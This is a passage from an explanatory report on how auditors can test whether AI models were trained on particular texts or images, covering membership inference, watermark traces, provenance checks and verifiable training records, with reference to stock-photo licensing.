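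In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured how well the test works when the comparison is available. They re-ran a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data order is public. They randomly chose one document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents and substituted the chosen documents for a small part of the original data. The comparison was the institute's released model, which had trained on the same data without those substitutions.

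At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once. If half of the documents an auditor tested had been in the training data, about 79% of the flags would be correct. If one in ten had been, about 30% would be correct. Tests that used no comparison model did little better than guessing. The main test caught most papers that the model had seen between four and eight times.

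The test is much stronger for collections. It needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. It needed 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained from the same recipe in a different data order, and 87 when the comparison model was the published checkpoint from before that stage. A photographer with hundreds of pictures in a library might therefore have a better case than one with a single picture, but would need a closely matched model and similar pictures that the developer had certainly not used, and would normally have neither for a commercial image generator.

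Similar items can also mislead the test. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, fine-tuned a language model on news articles and set the test to wrongly flag 1% of unseen ones. The test flagged 99.7% of articles that were not in the training data but had a near-duplicate there, such as a syndicated version. Removing close duplicates and retraining did not solve the problem. They conclude that a positive result can show exposure to a group of similar items without showing that the model trained on a particular one. This matters for licensing because a photographer may have licensed one frame from a shoot and kept back another that looks almost the same.

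Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of proof. A publisher could hide a random code in an article, choosing it from 1,000 possible codes, then check the probability the model assigns to each code. If the model had not trained on the article, the real code would have a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten, whatever else was in the training data. They also accept watermarks and the extraction of long passages that a model would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

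These methods do not answer the main question about the harbour image. The developer does not deny training on the stock library, so proving that the image was in the training set adds nothing. A code hidden in a photographer's picture would almost certainly be lost by the time the picture had been scraped to train a generator, a contributor had uploaded the generator's output, and another developer had trained a model on it.

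### Watermark traces in text models

A watermark in a model's output can leave a trace in another model trained on that output, a property researchers call radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this with text watermarks that use a secret key to favour certain words at each step of generation. They had Meta's Llama 2 write 100,000 watermarked instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the older Llama 1 on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked text.

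To test a suspect model, the owner of the watermark feeds it watermarked text and records which word it predicts next at each position. In this experiment the favoured words were a quarter of the vocabulary, so a model that had never trained on watermarked text should predict one about 25% of the time, or at about 2,500 of 10,000 positions. A model that predicted one at 2,700 positions would be 4.6 standard deviations above chance, a result expected about twice in a million tests of models that had never trained on watermarked text.

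The table gives the approximate share of watermarked training data at which the researchers found a result that a model trained without watermarked data would produce less than once in 100,000 tests.

| Access to the suspect model | Tester kept the watermarked text | Tester did not keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the weights | 1% | 5% |
| Only its written output | 1% | 10% |

These are low shares, but the method has a known false-positive rate, which membership inference lacks. Detection was also easier than it would usually be, because the researchers fine-tuned the model on only about 14 million tokens. A watermarked article in a large pretraining corpus would probably leave a much fainter trace. When the researchers fine-tuned a model again on human-written text, the evidence weakened but remained strong, with the odds of it arising by chance rising from about one in 10¹⁵ to one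 in 10⁸.

The test can also produce false positives. A model can copy phrases from the tester's watermarked prompts. When Sander and colleagues did not exclude those phrases from the count, the test indicated with near certainty that a model had trained on watermarked text when it had not. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) identifies another source of false positives. If the watermark does not act on each word separately, a model that writes similarly to the watermarked one can predict favoured words more often than chance without having trained on its output.

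Later work has extended the method to distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's answers. In *TextSeal* (2026), small models trained on watermarked reasoning improved about as much on a mathematics test as those trained on unwatermarked reasoning. Detection remained strong after controls for the amount of training data. A company could therefore watermark its chatbot's output to check whether rivals were training on it, without making the output noticeably less useful to customers.

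### Whether a trace could reveal a rival's images

The results for images are much less encouraging. In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) watermarked one model's images, trained a second model on them, and ran the watermark detector on the second model's output at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Type of model | Watermark found in first model's images | Watermark found in second model's images |
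|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion | 100% | 1% |
| Autoregressive | 90–97% | 29–38% |

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, compress pictures before learning from them. Meintz and colleagues found that this compression erased one watermark, while adding and removing noise during training erased others. The trace did not survive even when they trained the second model 800 times on a single watermarked picture.

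Researchers designed a new watermark for autoregressive image models, which build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. When a second model trained on the watermarked pictures, about 30 in 100 of its own pictures would carry the watermark, compared with one expected by chance, so an auditor could detect it easily by testing many pictures. But the second model had trained only on watermarked pictures, and the trace disappeared when the two models were of different types. *BitMark* (2025) reports strong transfer for another kind of autoregressive model, again after fine-tuning on watermarked images.

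*Training Data Attribution* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test, without a watermark, whether a suspect model was trained on an image generator's output. The generator's owner finds captions for which the generator closely reproduces its own training pictures, gives those captions to the suspect model, and compares the results. The method identified the source of a model's training data with more than 80% accuracy. When 30% of the suspect model's data came from the generator, the method's confidence score was just over 0.6, on a scale where 1 is certain. Adobe's reported share was only 5%, and that covered several companies' tools, so the signal would presumably be much weaker.

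*Training Data Provenance Verification* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related question of whether someone trained an image classifier on a particular generator's pictures. The method trains a reference classifier on that generator's output and checks whether the suspect classifier scores about as well as the reference on further pictures from the generator. It was more than 99% accurate on tiny images, but 79% accurate on larger, more realistic ones. Only one in five of the suspect models had trained on the generator's pictures, so clearing every model would have been 80% accurate. The only mixed training set tested was half synthetic.

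On this evidence, neither membership inference nor a watermark trace could show that a latent diffusion model was trained on a rival's images from a stock library. Detection is more likely if both models are autoregressive and of the same type, the rival watermarked its output, and its images made up a large part of the training data. Even then, only the holder of the watermark key could run the watermark test. Midjourney might have a commercial reason to run it, but the photographers whose work trained Midjourney would have no key. A negative result would not clear the developer, because training can erase the watermark.

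### Verifiable training records

An auditor can learn much more if the developer cooperates. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) points out that developers could in theory offer verifiable evidence that their data came from licensed sources, but typically make general claims that nobody can check.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to check which data produced a model. Before training, the developer computes a fingerprint of every item and combines the fingerprints into one number. That number determines both the model's random starting weights and the order in which it trains on the data. Changing a single item would produce an unrelated order, so the developer could not later claim that a more acceptable dataset had produced the same model.

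The developer saves copies of the model (checkpoints) throughout training and gives them to the auditor with the data and code. A model fits the data it has just seen better than data from earlier or later in the run, so the auditor can use a small sample to test whether each checkpoint was trained on the data that the developer says came just before it. If something looks wrong, the auditor repeats that segment of the training and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. Not counting this retraining, the tests would take about 1.3% as much computing as the original run.

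Choi and colleagues tried to cheat their system using the small language model GPT-2. The system detected a training record spliced together from two runs. It also detected a run in which they had secretly added data to one segment, because the weights changed by an unusual amount. But a modest amount of undeclared data in a few segments could escape detection, so they say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. In a corpus of a billion images, a million undeclared ones would be only 0.1% of the total.

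The method also requires the developer to show the auditor its data and weights. Later researchers have tried to avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a statement is true that don't reveal the information behind it. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a language model's answers to an authorised dataset while keeping both the data and the model private, and avoids the computation needed to prove every training step.

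In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) judge that proving a full training run would take too much computation for large language models. In their method, the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses test passages, and the developer proves how well the model performs on them. The core calculations take about a minute for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion. The proof does not show which data trained the model.

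For a licensed corpus, a committed list of fingerprints would be most useful combined with sampling. The auditor could choose 300 entries at random and ask for the files, their licences and evidence of how contributors made them. The developer could not replace a problematic file, because the new file's fingerprint would not match the list. The "Provenance Packet" that Mukherjee and Chang want developers to produce in court includes such a list, and Choi and colleagues' protocol would help show that the developer had not drawn it up after the lawsuit began.

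The protocol still proves only that the declared data was the data used. The generated harbour image has a fingerprint just as valid as the real photograph's, and its entry in the record would be just as correct. A library could add the contributor's AI label and the name of the tool to each entry when it accepts a file. The record would then show that nobody had changed those details later, but not that the contributor had given them truthfully.

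The table shows how each method applies to the four meanings of a clean model. None of the methods tests the customers' indemnity, which depends on the developer's contract and ability to pay.

| Method | A licence for every item | Consent, including upstream | Made by humans | Customers' protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset tracing | Finds missing and conflicting licences, but cannot confirm that the licensor held the rights | Stops at the contributor | Only if the creators disclosed their use of AI | Not tested |
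| Random sampling | Estimates the share of items without valid paperwork | Only if contributors name their tools and the tools' data is known | Limits the AI share, if the auditor can judge every item | Not tested |
| Membership inference | Weak evidence that the model trained on a known unlicensed item or something similar | Cannot trace upstream works | Not tested | Not tested |
| Watermark traces | Not tested | May identify an upstream text model, but not how its developer obtained its data | Can disprove the claim for some text models, but cannot confirm it | Not tested |
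| Verifiable training records | Show which files need a licence, with gaps for small additions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
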